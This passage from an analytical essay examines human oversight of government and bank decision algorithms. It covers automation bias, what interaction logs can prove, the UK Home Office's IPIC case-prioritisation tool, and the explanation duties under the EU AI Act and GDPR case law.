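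In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies that call for some form of human oversight and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also thought the policies cause harm by making it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms, because the presence of a person reassures the public, and by letting agencies and suppliers pass responsibility to front-line staff. He proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works, and that the public should be able to review this case before the agency goes ahead.

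Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, makes a similar argument about recent American rules. A reviewer can be formally responsible while deadlines and productivity targets leave little room for judgement. Spatola writes that in his own research on how people use automated advice, systems designed to give direct answers led people to rely on them more over time, and these people then missed even obvious errors. An agency might see faster decisions at first and count the system as a success. Spatola recommends testing whether officials can still detect failures after long use. His article is an opinion piece that gives no figures for these experiments, so it is stronger as an argument about institutions than as evidence of the effect's size.

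The critics' case is stronger in some settings than in others. The child-welfare screeners in Pennsylvania reduced a disparity in the tool's recommendations, helped by knowing what each caller had alleged. Excusing overseers altogether would not help either, because accountability for accuracy reduced errors in the flight simulation. It seems fairer to hold each party responsible for what it controls. The officer can answer for ignoring a wrong date of birth in the file, the bank for allowing her only two minutes, and the supplier for an explanation that misdescribed its model.

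### What a log can prove

An explanatory dialogue can help divide responsibility in this way because it can leave a record. If the bank stores the conversation, the committee can see what the officer asked, what the system answered, and when she made her decision. Suppose she asked whether the credit record matched the applicant's date of birth, and the system wrongly told her it did. The log would be her best defence, and it would give the committee reason to consider the supplier's responsibility. If the log showed that she had approved 50 refusals in 20 minutes without opening a single file, she would find it hard to claim she had exercised any judgement.

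The committee needs the calculated values as well as the transcript, because a reply can contain claims that the calculations do not support, as some of SimXAI's did, and the transcript alone would not reveal the mistake. It also needs the functions the system ran, their inputs, the version of the model, and the applicant's file as it stood that day. With all of these, someone could also submit altered versions of the file to the model later and test whether the stated reason predicts what the model does.

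The log still could not show whether the officer read or understood an answer, or what she did away from the screen. An officer who asked no questions may have phoned the applicant's employer instead, and one who asked a dozen may have abandoned a correct judgement because of the system's answers. In the Delft study, the group that spent the longest with the aid kept the fewest of its own correct answers. Measuring diligence by the number of questions could therefore reward the wrong officers.

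If a language model both makes a recommendation and explains it, the reasons it writes in the log may omit whatever actually changed the recommendation, such as a manager's remark in the notes. The file may show what did, if the bank kept it. The log also contains answers only to the questions someone asked, so a hundred careful conversations about individual scores might never mention what the scores predict.

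People may also ask different questions when they know someone will read them. An officer could type the same harmless question into every file to look thorough. She could also avoid asking about something that worries her, because a recorded doubt followed by an acceptance may look worse to the committee than no doubt at all. These are predictions, not findings, but they fit what Lerner and Tetlock reported about people who can guess what their audience wants. A committee could reduce the second risk by treating a recorded doubt as a sign of good work, even when the officer then made the wrong decision.

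### Who has to give reasons?

An organisation can make one choice more work than another by deciding which choices its staff must explain. The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool recommends the next action for officials to consider for people in the immigration system. The campaign group Privacy International obtained some of the training material after a year of freedom-of-information requests. According to the group's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. The group asks what would stop overworked officials from approving recommendations automatically.

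The Home Office described how IPIC works to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator for freedom of information and data protection, which recorded the account in its *Decision notice* (2024). According to the department, IPIC applies fixed rules to select cases, lists them in order of priority, and does not learn from data. An official then accepts or rejects each recommendation. The department said it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for how many they accept. Staff must also enter an accepted recommendation in a separate casework system before any action starts. The Commissioner accepted this account and noted that the user guides, which the Home Office had released with redactions, supported it.

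None of these statements concerns who has to write an explanation, so that claim depends on Privacy International's reading of the guides, which the group published before it had finished reviewing them. The notice does weaken the argument that accepting is less work, because an official who accepts has to enter the action in another system, which may take longer than explaining a rejection. The group also objects that officials can change a rejection for longer than an acceptance, which it sees as pressure to accept. But the extra time to reconsider could equally make rejecting feel safer.

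If officials have to explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one, that difference would still matter, in the Home Office or anywhere else. Suppose an official reviews 100 recommendations a day, thinks that ten are wrong, and needs three minutes to explain each rejection. Accepting all ten would save her half an hour of writing, leaving aside any later work. She is most likely to accept a recommendation she doubts when the doubt is mild, because a mild doubt is hard to put into words and may not seem worth three minutes. A second look could help most in those cases.

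An agency can have good reason to ask officials to explain rejections, since the explanations may show that a rule uses outdated records or sends the wrong cases to the top of the list. Tschiatschek and colleagues wanted ministries to collect such reasons. But if officials explain only their rejections, supervisors see no reasons for the acceptances, where any overreliance would be. The Home Office says it checks its data and rules once a year by taking a random sample from a rule or feature. That could find a faulty rule, but it doesn't check whether officials were right to accept the tool's recommendations.

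It would be fairer for the agency to ask for reasons in a random tenth of all cases, chosen after the official has decided. She would still write about ten explanations a day, roughly nine of them for acceptances, but rejecting a recommendation would no longer mean extra work. If she knew about the sampling in advance, she would also have to be ready to defend any of her 100 decisions. This fits Lerner and Tetlock's condition that people should know, before they make up their minds, that they may be questioned. The agency would receive far fewer explanations of rejections, though it could recover some of that information by letting officials choose a reason from a short menu.

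The public can also be denied details of how a system ranks cases. The person who requested the information wanted to see the parts the Home Office had blacked out. The department argued that people who knew how it chose and ranked cases could make sure theirs ranked low. The requester replied that nobody could do this without knowing each factor's weight and being able to control the factors. The Commissioner sided with the department, finding that disclosure would be likely to help people evade immigration controls. The department may be right about that risk, but withholding the details leaves the people affected unable to question its priorities. Even if an official explained every decision perfectly, outsiders would still not know what the ranking was for.

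### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets special duties for high-risk systems, which include those that judge people's creditworthiness or their eligibility for public benefits. Under Article 14, suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. The article also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

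These duties fall on the supplier and the organisation. Article 14 does not require the overseer to give reasons for her decision, and it sets no standard for how many errors she should catch. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, planted errors misled physicians despite their training. That finding would weaken a bank's argument that it had dealt with automation bias by warning its officers about it.

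The EU has postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an article in The National Law Review, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists individually, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

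Article 86 lets a person affected by a decision ask for an explanation if an organisation based the decision on the output of one of the listed high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must describe the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The bank therefore has to explain its own decision as well as the system's output, and it will probably need the officer's reasons to do so. If she can say only that she agreed with the recommendation, that may be an accurate but embarrassing account of the system's role. A diagnostic aid that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device falls outside this article.

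The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted these words in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated assessment that she was not creditworthy enough.

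The Court held that she had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach that result. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It might be enough to tell her the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much she may see. The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful, so a plausible story that did not match the calculation would fail the test.

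This right applies at least to decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21), the Court held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The right may therefore still apply when bank officers sign off on decisions, if they nearly always follow the score. Records of how often they depart from the score, and why, could then matter in court.

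None of these rights expressly entitles an overseer or an applicant to learn a system's objective. Annex IV of the AI Act does require suppliers of high-risk systems to include "what the system is designed to optimise for" in their technical documentation. Suppliers keep this documentation for public authorities.

| Rule | Who receives the information | Does it expressly include the objective? |
|---|---|---|
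| AI Act, Article 14 | The overseer | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | No |
| AI Act, Annex IV | Public authorities | Yes |
| GDPR, as interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | The person affected | No |

A court could decide that the "principles actually applied" to someone's data include what the score was built to predict. The ruling does not state this, and the kind of answer it suggests would often leave out what the score predicts. An applicant who learns that a higher income would have changed the result still can't tell whether the model estimates her chance of repaying or the bank's expected profit from her.

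Suppliers must give organisations instructions that state the system's intended purpose, so the overseer does get something close to the objective. But the stated purpose of the care-management algorithm alone would not have revealed that it predicted costs. A hospital or bank that wants its staff to know the objective can ask for the relevant part of the technical documentation before it signs the contract, and show it to those who will have to defend the decisions.
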